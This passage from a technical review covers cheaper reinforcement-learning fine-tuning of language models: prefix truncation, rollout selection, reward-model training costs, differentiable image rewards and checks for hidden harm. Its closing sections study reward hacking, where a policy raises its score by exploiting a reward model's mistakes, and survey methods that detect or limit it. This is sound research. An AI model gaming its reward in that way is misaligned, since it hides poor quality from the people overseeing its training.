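| S-GRPO | – | 0.82 s | 1.81 s | 2.66 s | 25.3% | 36.7% |
| First 512 tokens | – | – | – | – | 23.1% | 34.8% |
| PS-PPO, uniform cutoff | – | – | – | – | 23.5% | 35.7% |
| PS-PPO, optimised cutoff | 0.43 s | 0.32 s | 1.01 s | 1.77 s | 26.0% | 37.9% |

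PS-PPO's update took 45% less time than DAPO's and used 15–17% less peak memory than methods that train on full responses. The entropy mask saved neither time nor memory. PS-PPO and DAPO were about equally accurate. PS-PPO's half-point lead on the Qwen model comes almost entirely from AIME 2025, where it solved one more of the 30 problems.

The optimised cutoffs beat the uniform ones by more than two points on both models, even though the uniform ones kept about 512 tokens on average. On the Qwen model, a budget of 64 tokens shortened the update to 1.15 seconds but cut average accuracy to 34.0%, while budgets of 256 and 512 took longer and did not improve accuracy.

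These times leave out generation, so the whole run speeds up much less. If generation takes 70% of a step and the update takes the rest, shortening the update by 45% shortens the step by about 14%, making it 1.16 times faster.

The update saving grows with response length:

| Maximum length | PS-PPO update | DAPO update | PS-PPO accuracy | DAPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 1.77 s | 3.23 s | 38.3% | 37.3% |
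| 2,048 tokens | 2.02 s | 4.93 s | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 4,096 tokens | 2.39 s | 7.78 s | 42.1% | 42.2% |

Accuracy here is the Qwen model's average over MATH-500 and the two AIME sets. At 4,096 tokens, the update takes 69% less time. If generation still takes 70% of the step, that would shorten the step by 21%. But longer responses usually increase generation's share. At 87%, as in Cheng and colleagues' long run, the saving would be only 9%.

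### With a reward model

Most of this evidence comes from problems with checkable answers, but Hwang and Kim also tested PS-PPO with learned reward models. One task was to write positive continuations of film reviews, and the other was to answer prompts from a human preference dataset on helpfulness.

| Model | Method | Training time | Peak memory | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Before training | – | – | 4.93 |
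| Qwen2.5-3B | DAPO | 7.3 hours | 73.8 GB | 7.07 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PS-PPO | 3.2 hours | 42.8 GB | 6.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | – | – | 5.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DAPO | 11.3 hours | 77.9 GB | 8.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PS-PPO | 4.4 hours | 45.7 GB | 7.85 |

PS-PPO used far less time and memory but achieved only 84% of DAPO's improvement on the smaller model and 89% on the larger one. DAPO scored higher on both tasks with both models. Hwang and Kim do not say whether their reported hours include generation. If the hours include it, updates must have taken at least 61% of DAPO's time on the Llama model.

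The way PS-PPO handles graded scores may explain part of the shortfall. To set the cutoffs, the trainer has to label each response a success or a failure, so it draws the label at random, with probability σ(r) of success for a reward of r. (The update still uses the original reward.) A reward of 6, about the average PS-PPO reached on the helpfulness task with the smaller model, gives a success label 99.8% of the time. Unless the trainer rescales the rewards first, nearly every group will contain only successes, with no failures to compare them to. Subtracting the group's average reward before drawing labels might help.

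### Uniform random cuts

Sang and colleagues use the same reweighting with a simpler rule, random prefix cutting. Each cutoff is equally likely to fall anywhere from token 100 to the end, so the trainer needs no estimate of where the useful tokens are. For a response of T tokens with a minimum prefix of C, token t survives with probability

$$\frac{T-t+1}{T-C+1}\quad\text{for } t > C$$

The trainer keeps an average of 550 tokens from a 1,000-token response. Token 550 is kept half the time and given double weight when it is. The last token is kept only one time in 901 and then given a weight of 901, so the end of a response contributes rare but very large gradient terms. Averaged over the response, reweighting multiplies the expected squared size of a term by about 6.8, compared with 2 when the trainer masks a random half of the tokens. The simpler rule therefore needs less computation but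 adds more noise.

Sang and colleagues ran each method five times on 16 H100 GPUs:

| Model | Method | Update | Whole step | Peak memory | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 311.5 s | 628.0 s | 47.7 GB | 76.8% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random prefix | 220.3 s | 400.5 s | 39.2 GB | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 166.6 s | 291.2 s | 35.8 GB | 61.0% | 25.9% |
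| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Random prefix | 121.9 s | 230.4 s | 29.2 GB | 67.0% | 17.0% |

On Qwen3-8B, the update took 29% less time and peak memory fell by 18%, with accuracy close to GRPO's. It is less clear that accuracy matched GRPO's on Qwen2.5-Math, where the AIME 2024 score dropped by nine points. The runs varied widely, as one would expect from a noisier gradient, so the confidence intervals still overlap.

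On Qwen3-8B, the whole step became 227 seconds shorter, but the update accounts for only 91 of that. The other 136 seconds came from generation and other work outside the update, which the method isn't supposed to change. The policy may have started writing shorter responses, and fixed cuts showed a similar drop. Counting only the shorter update, the saving is about 15% of the step on both models. Sang and colleagues cite other work that puts generation at about 70% of training time, but in their own runs everything outside the update took 50% and 43% of the step. If that share were 70%, a 29% shorter update would save only 9% of the step.

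### Cutting responses or dropping them

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *BPPO*, tested both approaches in one system. Their method keeps only the shortest correct and the shortest incorrect response in each group, then trains on a fixed number of tokens from the start of each, equal to half the average response length. These are the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, with 16 responses per prompt:

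| Update uses | Training time | Speed-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 responses | 12,409 s | 1.00 | 76.6% |
| The start of all 16 | 11,398 s | 1.09 | 76.4% |
| Two whole responses | 3,942 s | 3.15 | 76.9% |
| Two whole responses, batch refilled from other prompts | 2,270 s | 5.47 | 76.6% |
| The start of two responses, batch refilled | 2,021 s | 6.14 | 75.9% |

Training on prefixes alone made runs only 1.06 to 1.20 times faster in all the main comparisons, while choosing two responses and refilling the batch made runs 2.6 to 5.6 times faster.

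But the time saved by the prefix method is suspiciously small. Dropping 14 of the 16 responses cut the time by 68%, so work on those responses must have taken at least that much of the run. Removing half the tokens should then have saved about a third of the time, but it saved only 8%. The software may have masked the later tokens instead of cutting them, in which case this comparison doesn't measure how much time cutting them would save.

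Accuracy barely fell here, although fixed cuts did serious harm in Sang and colleagues' runs. A limit based on the average response length does not cut the shortest responses, so the policy still trains on some endings.

### Late corrections

Training on prefixes can miss some of the most useful tokens because they come late in the response. For example, a model may correct an error near the end, and a trainer that usually cuts before that point will rarely reinforce that behavior.

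Hwang and Kim reply that the reweighting preserves the late tokens' average contribution. They also tested how often late corrections decide the outcome. They took solutions to MATH-500 problems, kept the first half or three quarters of each, and had the model finish it 32 times. They counted a solution as a late recovery if it was correct but fewer than 80% of the new endings were.

| Model | Late recoveries from the halfway point | From three quarters |
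|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.9% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.9% | 8.6% |

For more than nine in ten correct solutions, the model was already likely to succeed with a quarter of the text still to write. This overstates how much the beginning of a response determines whether it is correct, because MATH-500 is easy for these models. On many of its problems, a model would succeed over 80% of the time from the prompt alone. Those problems also contribute little to GRPO training, since most of their groups have uniform rewards. Late recoveries are probably more common on the problems that do produce a gradient, so a test restricted to those would be more convincing.

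Sun and colleagues used harder problems and had several DeepSeek-R1 models continue from the first 15% of correct and incorrect solutions. Starting from an incorrect solution's opening lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points on AIME 2024. Adding "wait" or "however" after the bad opening, to prompt the model to reconsider, recovered at most 9.2 points.

That result supports training on beginnings, but it can also be read as an argument against it. If models seldom recover from a bad start, they still have to learn to recover, and the examples to learn from are the few responses that do. Under PS-PPO, the policy would be trained on those corrections only occasionally and with very large weights, and a trainer that clips gradients would then shrink the resulting updates.

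## Reducing the cost of training the reward model

Training a conventional reward model once takes a small share of the total compute used in RLHF. The share grows when developers retrain the model repeatedly or train one that writes out its reasoning. Most published methods for selecting preference data reduce the number of human labels needed or improve the reward model, and several add backward passes.

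### What one training run takes

Each preference pair contains two texts, made up of the same prompt with a different response. With P pairs, an average of T tokens per text and the usual 6N operations per token, one pass over the data takes

$$C = 6N \cdot 2P \cdot T$$

Reward models that output only a score are normally trained for one epoch. *RLBFF* (2025) trains them for only one because they tend to overfit after that.

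Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released about 40,000 human-labelled pairs and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The English part has 32,413 pairs. Its prompts, including earlier turns of the conversation, average about 2,770 characters and its responses about 1,830, which makes roughly 1,150 tokens per text at four characters per token. Training therefore processes about 75 million tokens and takes 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that is 22 GPU-hours. (The figure is slightly high, because training leaves out ties.)

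The actual run took 24 node-hours (192 GPU-hours, with eight GPUs per node), nearly nine times the estimate. Padding, validation and communication between GPUs may explain part of the gap. Policy training still took far longer. The table compares it with the earlier dataset *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which also used 70-billion-parameter models.

| H100 node-hours | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
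|---|---|---|
| Reward model that outputs a score | 8 | 24 |
| Policy training | 50 (PPO), 64 (REINFORCE) | 900 (430 steps) |
| Reward models that write out reasoning | – | 1,304–3,264 |

In the newer project, training the reward model took the same time as 11 or 12 steps of policy training. Eliminating it would have saved 2.6% of the combined time. In the older project, which had much shorter policy runs, the saving would have been 11–14%.

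The trainer can avoid some work without dropping any pairs. When labellers rank several responses to one prompt, it can run each response once and reuse its score in every comparison, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Nine responses form 36 pairs, so this takes nine forward and backward passes instead of 72. The two texts in a pair also share their prompt, which makes up 60% of each text in the English HelpSteer3 data. Processing the prompt once, as PrefixFlow does for GRPO groups, would cut the tokens per pair by about 30%.

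### Retraining, ensembles and written reasoning

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses drift away from those it was trained on. Training it ten times instead of once, at 24 node-hours each, would raise its share of the HelpSteer3 compute budget from 2.6% to 21%. Updating it on every rollout would take even more compute, adding 6N operations per token to the existing 12N in a pipeline with a policy, a reward model and a reference model of equal size.

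An ensemble multiplies the compute for reward model training by the number of models, but scoring may matter more. With three reward models of the policy's size, every rollout needs three scoring passes, which raises the pipeline's compute from 10N to 14N throughout policy training. Low-rank adapters reduce the memory an ensemble needs, but each member still needs its own forward pass.

Reward models that write a critique before giving a score need much more compute to train and run than conventional ones. Wang and colleagues trained theirs with reinforcement learning, which took 54 to 136 times as long as training the conventional model and longer than training the policy. The best of them scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, compared with 82.4% for the best conventional model. The critique-writing models also need over 100 times as much compute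 to score a response, so Wang and colleagues consider them much less practical for RLHF.

This is the only case where training a reward model resembles the policy runs in earlier sections. The model generates several critiques for the same example and learns from their rewards, so a trainer can drop groups with uniform rewards or train on part of each group. Generation probably limits the saving here too.

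### Freezing the language model

Low-rank adapters reduce training only from 6N to a little over 4N operations per token. Freezing the language model and training only a new output layer takes about 2N, because the backward pass stops at the lowest trained layer. The trainer can also store the frozen model's outputs and reuse them in later epochs.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) trains only the last layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. *IntelliAsk* (2026) attaches small transformer heads to a frozen 20-billion-parameter model to judge research questions. But freezing can reduce quality. *Less is Enough* (2026) found, across several kinds of preference test, that adapters gave consistently larger improvements than training the output layer alone.

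Freezing is most useful when the reward model changes throughout policy training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) introduces R2M, which updates the reward model after every policy step but trains only its scoring head and one added attention module. The module takes as input the policy's internal vectors, which the policy update has already computed. For an 8-billion-parameter policy and reward model, the module has about 34 million parameters.

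R2M needs no new human labels because it uses the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as a preference pair. It also adds a second loss term that widens the differences between scores. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the scoring head raised it to 31.0%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

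Huang and colleagues describe the added cost as negligible. Their main results don't include a run that updates the whole reward model at every step, so they don't show how much freezing reduces quality. The method could also strengthen a mistaken preference with each update, because the new pairs come from the reward model's own scores.

### Which pairs to keep

The loss for a pair depends on Δ, the preferred response's score minus the other's, and the size of its gradient is proportional to σ(−Δ). This factor is 0.12 when the model ranks the pair correctly by two points, 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.88 when the model is wrong by two points. Selecting pairs by gradient size alone would therefore favour those the model gets wrong, and in human preference data many of those are mislabelled.

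Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, keep the pairs with the largest absolute gaps instead. They train a reward model on all the data, use it to score every pair, and then train a new model on the pairs they keep. When GPT-4 judged a sample of pairs repeatedly, its verdicts were more consistent on pairs with large gaps and agreed more often with the human labels.

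They tested this Preference Difference filter on about 120,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then ran PPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answer to the answer labeled as preferred in the dataset.

| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
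| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

These are each method's best results over several subset sizes, which biases both subset columns upward. Filtering raised the reward models' "calibrated accuracy", their average confidence in the human label, but training on clear-cut pairs would be expected to do that. The models were no better at picking the preferred response on held-out data. The better policies are stronger evidence that filtering improves quality, but it doesn't save compute, because the first model has to train on every pair before filtering starts.

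Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use the opposite rule and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap. Their gap comes from a model that has already been through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The implicit reward of a response is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

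where π is the DPO-trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before DPO and β is a constant. The trainer can calculate the gap for a pair with four forward passes.

| Training data | All pairs | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| Skywork | 78.1% | 75.9% | 71.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| RLHFlow | 75.6% | 75.2% | 73.9% |

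The figures are accuracy on RewardBench, another test of picking the better response. Training on the selected tenth of the data gave higher accuracy than training on a random tenth on all four datasets, though training on the full data did better on three of them.

Training on a tenth of the pairs removes 90% of the backward passes, but scoring all the pairs to select that tenth takes more compute than this saves. Qi and colleagues scored pairs with 8-billion-parameter models and trained a reward model of about 2.6 billion parameters. Per token of average text length, scoring a pair takes about 64 billion operations and training on it takes 31 billion. Scoring every pair and training on a tenth of them therefore takes more than twice the compute of training on them all. If all the models were the same size, the method would save about 23% of the compute. Reusing the scores for several training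 runs, as Qi and colleagues suggest, would also reduce the compute per run.

The two rules are hard to compare because the papers used different data and measured the gap with different models. The small-gap rule looks riskier when labels are noisy. It ranks pairs by signed gap, so it first selects the pairs where the scoring model disagrees most strongly with the label.

### Saving labels instead

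Labels usually cost much more than the compute to train on them. HelpSteer3-Preference collected three to five judgements per pair, so its English part needed at least 97,000 judgements. At an assumed price of $1 each, those labels would cost at least $97,000, while 192 GPU-hours of training at $3 per hour would cost under $600. A method that avoids labels can therefore save money even if it adds many backward passes.

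UGDA, from Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, chooses which of the policy's own responses deserve new labels. It trains three reward models as adapters and uses their average score to train a policy with PPO. It then selects and uses data in four steps:

1. Keep the half of the responses on which the three reward models disagree most.
2. Compute each remaining response's gradient and compare its direction with the average gradient on validation examples.
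3. Keep the half that match best, which leaves a quarter of the original responses.
4. Have GPT-4 rate these from 1 to 5, retrain the reward models on the ratings, and train the policy again.

With 2-billion-parameter reward models, the resulting policy scored 0.83 for helpfulness according to a larger reward model, compared with 0.69 after retraining on a random quarter of the responses, also labelled by GPT-4. The selection made better use of the same number of labels. But for each checkpoint it uses, step 2 needs a backward pass for half of the responses, twice as many as one epoch of retraining a single reward model on the final quarter.

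*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty et al., 2025) starts with labels from GPT-4o and has people correct only the doubtful ones. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels ranks the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label. Pairs with strong support keep their labels. Where the scores strongly contradict the label, RLTHF flips it automatically. People label the pairs ranked just above these, where errors are common but the right answer is unclear. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the pairs that seem reliable.

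In each round, people label 4% of a random quarter of the data, or 1% of the full dataset. On Anthropic's data, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, labeling 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

These accuracies probably overstate how well the method would work with real annotators. Before the experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped the 25% (20% for the summaries) that contradicted its predictions. They then treated the resulting labels as correct. This removed many of the labels that are hardest for a reward model to learn, which real annotators would still produce.

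| Method | Labels needed | Backward passes to train reward models, compared with one epoch on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Difference filter | All pairs | 140–160% |
| Smallest-gap 10% | All pairs | 10%, plus the scoring passes |
| UGDA | All original pairs, plus GPT-4 ratings for 25% of the policy's responses | More than 300%, with three models |
| RLTHF, six rounds | People label 6%, GPT-4o the rest | Up to 175% per epoch |

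### When the gradient passes through the reward model

In all of these methods, the reward model stays frozen during the policy update and supplies only a number. With image generators, the trainer can also use the reward model's gradient. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of, say, 50 steps, running the same network each time. Because each step is a smooth function of the one before, the trainer can differentiate the reward model's score with respect to the finished image and backpropagate the gradient through the steps to the generator's weights.

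Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) do this in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, which introduced DRaFT. If the network turns image $x_t$ into $x_{t-1} = f_\theta(x_t)$ and r is the score of the final image $x_0$, the full gradient is

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{50} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t)}{\partial \theta}$$

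The truncated version, DRaFT-K, keeps only the gradient terms for the last K steps. The generator runs the earlier steps without storing activations, and the trainer treats their result as a constant. With K = 1, only the final step needs a backward pass. The update still affects every step because they all use the same weights.

If a forward pass through the generator takes 1 unit of compute, a backward pass with adapters takes about 1 more, and recomputing activations takes another 1. Back-propagating through all 50 steps then takes about 150 units per image, including generation, while back-propagating through only one step (K = 1) takes about 52. The reward model adds a forward pass and a backward pass, which take similar amounts of compute because its weights are frozen and need no gradients.

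After this cut, nearly all the remaining compute goes to generation. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, therefore gets more training signal from each image. It adds fresh noise to the finished image several times, repeats the last denoising step for each noisy copy and averages the gradients.

Two other methods choose differently which denoising steps to back-propagate through. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu et al., 2023) introduced ReFL, which stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image directly from there and back-propagates through that one prediction. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal et al., 2023) introduced AlignProp, which randomly chooses how many steps to back-propagate through for each update. The last steps mostly settle fine detail, so back-propagating through more steps gives the reward more direct influence over composition.

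The score normally can't be backpropagated through sampled text to the policy's weights, because each token is a discrete choice. If the random draw is held fixed, a tiny change in the weights almost always produces the same token, and occasionally a completely different one. The derivative of the score with respect to the weights is therefore zero or undefined. The policy gradient avoids this problem by differentiating the token's probability instead.

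A trainer could replace each token with a weighted average of all possible tokens, which changes smoothly. But the reward model would then score inputs unlike any text it was trained on, and the policy and reward model would need matching vocabularies. Each update would also need an additional backward pass through the reward model.

Even for images, direct gradients can lead a generator to produce high-scoring outputs that people don't prefer, because the gradients point towards any change that raises the score, including changes that exploit the reward model's mistakes. ReFL counters this by mixing in the generator's original training loss, which takes additional backward passes.

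## Checking that the saving is real and the model unharmed

A screen that halves the number of rollouts in the update may not speed up the run, and even if it does, the resulting model may be worse. The first thing to check is the trainer's code, because a mistake there invalidates every later comparison.

### The implementation

The trainer has to remove unselected rollouts before it forms batches, because masking them saves almost no computation. In Xu and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs, plain GRPO processed 512 rollouts in 16 consecutive batches of 32. PODS generated rollouts 128 at a time and kept 32 from each set, so it needed only four batches. Cutting each of the 16 batches to eight rollouts would have removed the same amount of arithmetic but kept the overhead of all 16 batches.

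The trainer should then repack the remaining responses, joining short ones into full sequences with attention blocked between them, and distribute them so that each GPU gets a similar number of tokens. Suppose eight GPUs hold 16 rollouts each and the screen keeps a quarter of them at random. Without redistribution, each GPU keeps four on average, but the busiest keeps about 6.5 and the others wait for it, so the update takes 41% of its former time instead of 25%.

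Osband notes that the Kondo gate saves nothing on a single device unless backpropagation is sparse or packed. In distributed training, delight could instead set each sample's priority in the trainer's queue, which would admit only samples whose delight is above the current price.

The divisor in the loss also needs attention. If the screen keeps m of n rollouts, the trainer can compute either of these:

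$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{kept}} A_i\nabla\log\pi(y_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in\text{kept}} A_i\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$$

When the removed rollouts all had zero advantage, the summed gradient must be divided by the original number of rollouts, n, to match the ordinary gradient. When the trainer skips rollouts at random, dividing by the number kept, m, matches it on average. The two results differ by a factor of n/m, which Adam largely cancels if it stays constant. But the number of groups with uniform rewards varies from step to step, so the wrong divisor makes the step size vary too. It also changes how often gradient clipping takes effect.

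Fewer rollouts make the gradient noisier, so the best learning rate may be lower. With Adam, a common starting point is to scale the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, then try values on either side. Halving the rollouts would mean multiplying the learning rate by about 0.71.

Two tests on a fixed batch catch most mistakes. First, the gradient should match the ordinary trainer's, apart from rounding, when the screen keeps every rollout. Second, it should still match when the screen removes only zero-advantage rollouts and there is no penalty for drifting from the reference model. Once both tests pass, the measured update time should fall roughly in line with the token count.

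### A fair comparison

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of budget matters. The researchers gave each method the same number of generated tokens or the same GPU time, counting generation, scoring, updates, weight transfers and any discarded samples. The project took 1,668 training runs on six small models.

One Monte-Carlo reward method scores each step of a solution by sampling several continuations from it. On mathematics problems, it scored 1.5 points higher than plain GRPO after the same number of updates. But it scored 14.3 points lower at equal tokens, because the continuations used 91% of its tokens, and 7.8 points lower at equal GPU time. GPU time is the more useful measure for judging a method that screens out some backward passes, since skipping an update doesn't reduce the number of tokens generated. Methods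 like PODS may generate extra rollouts to choose from, so they should be compared at both equal tokens and equal GPU time.

Singh and colleagues also tested a way to screen prompts. The trainer drew 24 candidate prompts, predicted the policy's success on each from a single forward pass, and trained on the six closest to 50% plus two chosen at random. At equal GPU time, this raised accuracy by 1.0 point on a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.5 on a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Choosing at random from the same 24 candidates did not reproduce the gain, so the predictions mattered. However, plain GRPO with double the initial learning rate came within half a point of the screen. A comparison with only an untuned baseline would therefore have overstated the screen's benefit, since changing that one setting provides most of the improvement.

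A method that selects which responses to train on needs two controls. The first uses the same code but keeps a random subset of the same size. The second generates fewer responses and trains on all of them. It is usually harder to beat because it also saves generation compute.

Small differences take many seeds to measure. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), three runs of a GRPO variant on a 1-billion-parameter model had win rates with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If two methods each have a standard deviation of about 5 points, three runs of each give a 95% interval of roughly ±11 points on the difference, so the comparison could miss serious harm to the model.

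Singh and colleagues used 54 and 60 seeds for the prompt screen. Under each seed, both methods saw the same prompts and evaluation samples, which removes some of the noise. They also fixed the acceptable margin before the runs and used the first evaluation after the budget ran out instead of picking the best checkpoint. To show that a screen does no harm, the whole confidence interval has to lie inside the margin; a non-significant difference between a few noisy runs isn't enough. The learning-rate schedule should also end when the budget does. Kaddour and colleagues found that earlier speed-up claims were flawed because their schedules did not.

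### Which screens change the expected gradient

On average, an unbiased screen gives the same gradient as ordinary training, so its remaining risk is noise. A biased screen can lead training to a different policy, no matter how many samples it processes.

| Screen | Expected gradient | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removing zero-advantage groups | Unchanged | Losing the drift penalty on those prompts |
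| Removing them and refilling the batch, as in DAPO | Same direction, larger | Extra generation |
| Skipping at random | Unchanged | More noise |
| Random prefixes with reweighting | Unchanged | Rare, very large gradient terms |
| PODS, CPPO or leverage, right-or-wrong rewards | Prompts count differently | Too much weight on very hard or very easy prompts |
| The same methods, graded rewards | Changed | Errors in extreme scores |
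| Fixed prefixes | Changed | No training on endings |
| Delightful Policy Gradient, Kondo gate | Changed by design | Lucky draws and neglected failures |

Refilling preserves the direction of the average gradient because uniform groups contribute nothing to it. The average over the remaining groups is therefore the ordinary average divided by the share of groups that remain.

Bias alone is no reason to reject a screen, since DG learned faster than ordinary policy gradient in Osband's experiments. But with a biased screen, small changes elsewhere need a new test. For example, Osband points out that a different baseline can change the expected direction of the update in DG, whereas it changes only the noise in ordinary policy gradient.

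Measuring the gradient's direction on a few batches can't replace a training run. When Singh and colleagues gave the Monte-Carlo reward a large weight, its contribution to the update kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient, but accuracy still fell from 25% to 12%.

### Signs of harm

In that failed run, entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58 and the policy drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point as in runs with a small weight. Falling entropy is the more familiar warning, because a policy that keeps giving the same answers produces more uniform groups and has less to learn from. But YSS and colleagues also saw a model become increasingly random before it collapsed. Entropy that is much higher or lower than in the unscreened run is worth investigating.

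Drift is usually measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the policy's responses. A screened policy may move further in each step, so it helps to plot quality against drift as well as against time.

A smooth training curve is weak evidence that the model is unharmed. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained small student models on their own responses, using a teacher model's probabilities as the reward. In one student-teacher pairing, the loss settled as smoothly as in a successful run, yet 99.4% of the student's final responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Accuracy on competition problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so tracking it would not have revealed the failure either. The training log should therefore include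 response length, the share of truncated responses and a measure of repetition.

### Corrupted rewards and stale data

The most direct tests of delight on bad data come from Osband's paper on distributed friction. They reuse the sequence-reversal task, with ten tokens and 1,000 training steps, and compare delight against PPO, PMPO and importance-weighted policy gradient.

| Problem | How Osband simulated it | Result |
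|---|---|---|
| Stale rollouts | Responses came from any of the last 101 versions of the policy | DG beat every rival, even when the rivals' delay was at most one step |
| Mismatched software | Fixed random shifts in the generator's output scores, standard deviation 0.3 | DG's error was below 1%, the rivals' above 30% |
| Faulty generator | 0.3% of responses were all zeros | DG reached a low error, the rivals stayed above 10% |
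| Corrupted rewards | A coin flip replaced 1% of rewards | DG's error was substantially lower than any rival's |

Osband then combined stale rollouts, faulty responses, corrupted rewards, an occasional correct example and a reward that penalised partial success. After 10,000 steps, DG solved sequences of up to about 13 tokens, compared with 8 for PMPO, 5 for PPO and 3.5 for policy gradient.

DG already had a large lead on this task with clean data, so the gaps don't measure robustness alone. The corrupted rewards were also an easy kind of error, because a coin flip doesn't depend on what the policy wrote and the policy can't learn to cause it. A reward model that overrates a certain phrase does so every time, so the policy can learn to use that phrase more often. Osband calls the result "false delight" and names reward hacking, checker errors and noisy rewards as its causes, the last of which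 covers the slot-machine failure.

These experiments tested DG, not the Kondo gate. Osband left stale data out of the gate's sequence experiments, and neither paper includes a complete distributed training system. For practical use, Osband recommends limiting the size of advantages and surprisals, and correcting for old rollouts when their original probabilities are reliable.

### Learned rewards

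Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. It also happens without screening, so the unscreened run needs the same checks. Ono and colleagues used a larger "gold" model in place of human judges to label pairs of responses. They trained a smaller reward model on those labels, then trained the policy on the smaller model's scores.

On a summarisation task, those scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores peaked at a drift of around 100 and then fell. The smaller model's accuracy on the policy's own responses dropped towards 50%, which is chance level. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%. With a very small drift penalty, quality collapsed even under Ono and colleagues' proposed remedy, so using a screen shouldn't mean giving up the penalty.

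Whether favouring high scores makes reward hacking worse depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If true quality and the errors are independent and both follow bell curves, errors make up the same proportion of an extreme score as of a moderate one. Rare, large errors, however, are concentrated among the highest scores. If 1% of responses got an undeserved bonus of five standard deviations, PODS, keeping 16 responses out of 64, would retain nearly all of them, and they would make up 4% of the update instead of 1%. One of them would be the top-scoring response in 47% of groups.

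Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest scores drive reward hacking, because the reward model can't distinguish excellent responses from very good ones. In Cui and colleagues' failed distillation run, for example, the tenth of responses with the highest advantages before training had almost no correct answers and the most repetition, so selecting for high advantage would have kept the worst of the batch. Removing the loss from responses that hit the length limit left only about 10% of responses in the update, yet it raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. This heavy cut helped because it used a sign of quality independent of the reward. Similarly, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in some settings, samples whose reward had risen during training were more likely than average to be hacks.

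*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) treats high-reward rollouts as suspicious if they would push the policy in a different direction from the rest of the batch. It detects them from the policy's internal vectors, without extra backward passes through the policy, and replaces them with other responses to the same prompt. It outperformed PODS on dialogue with a learned reward model and held up better when Zhou and colleagues corrupted the rewards. These results don't establish that PODS speeds up hacking. GEOALIGN saves no backward passes, because the number of rollouts stays the same.

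Ono and colleagues' remedy offers some support for large advantages and some evidence against delight. They estimate how far the reward model's final layer would have to change before a response's advantage switched sign:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

Here $h_j$ is the reward model's internal vector for the response and $\bar h$ is the group's average vector. Responses with a larger $\Delta_j$ agreed with the gold model more often, so at a given distance from the average, a larger advantage is more trustworthy. But at a given advantage, a response farther from the average is less trustworthy, while delight ranks unusual responses higher. Delight measures unusualness differently, so this conflict may not always arise in practice.

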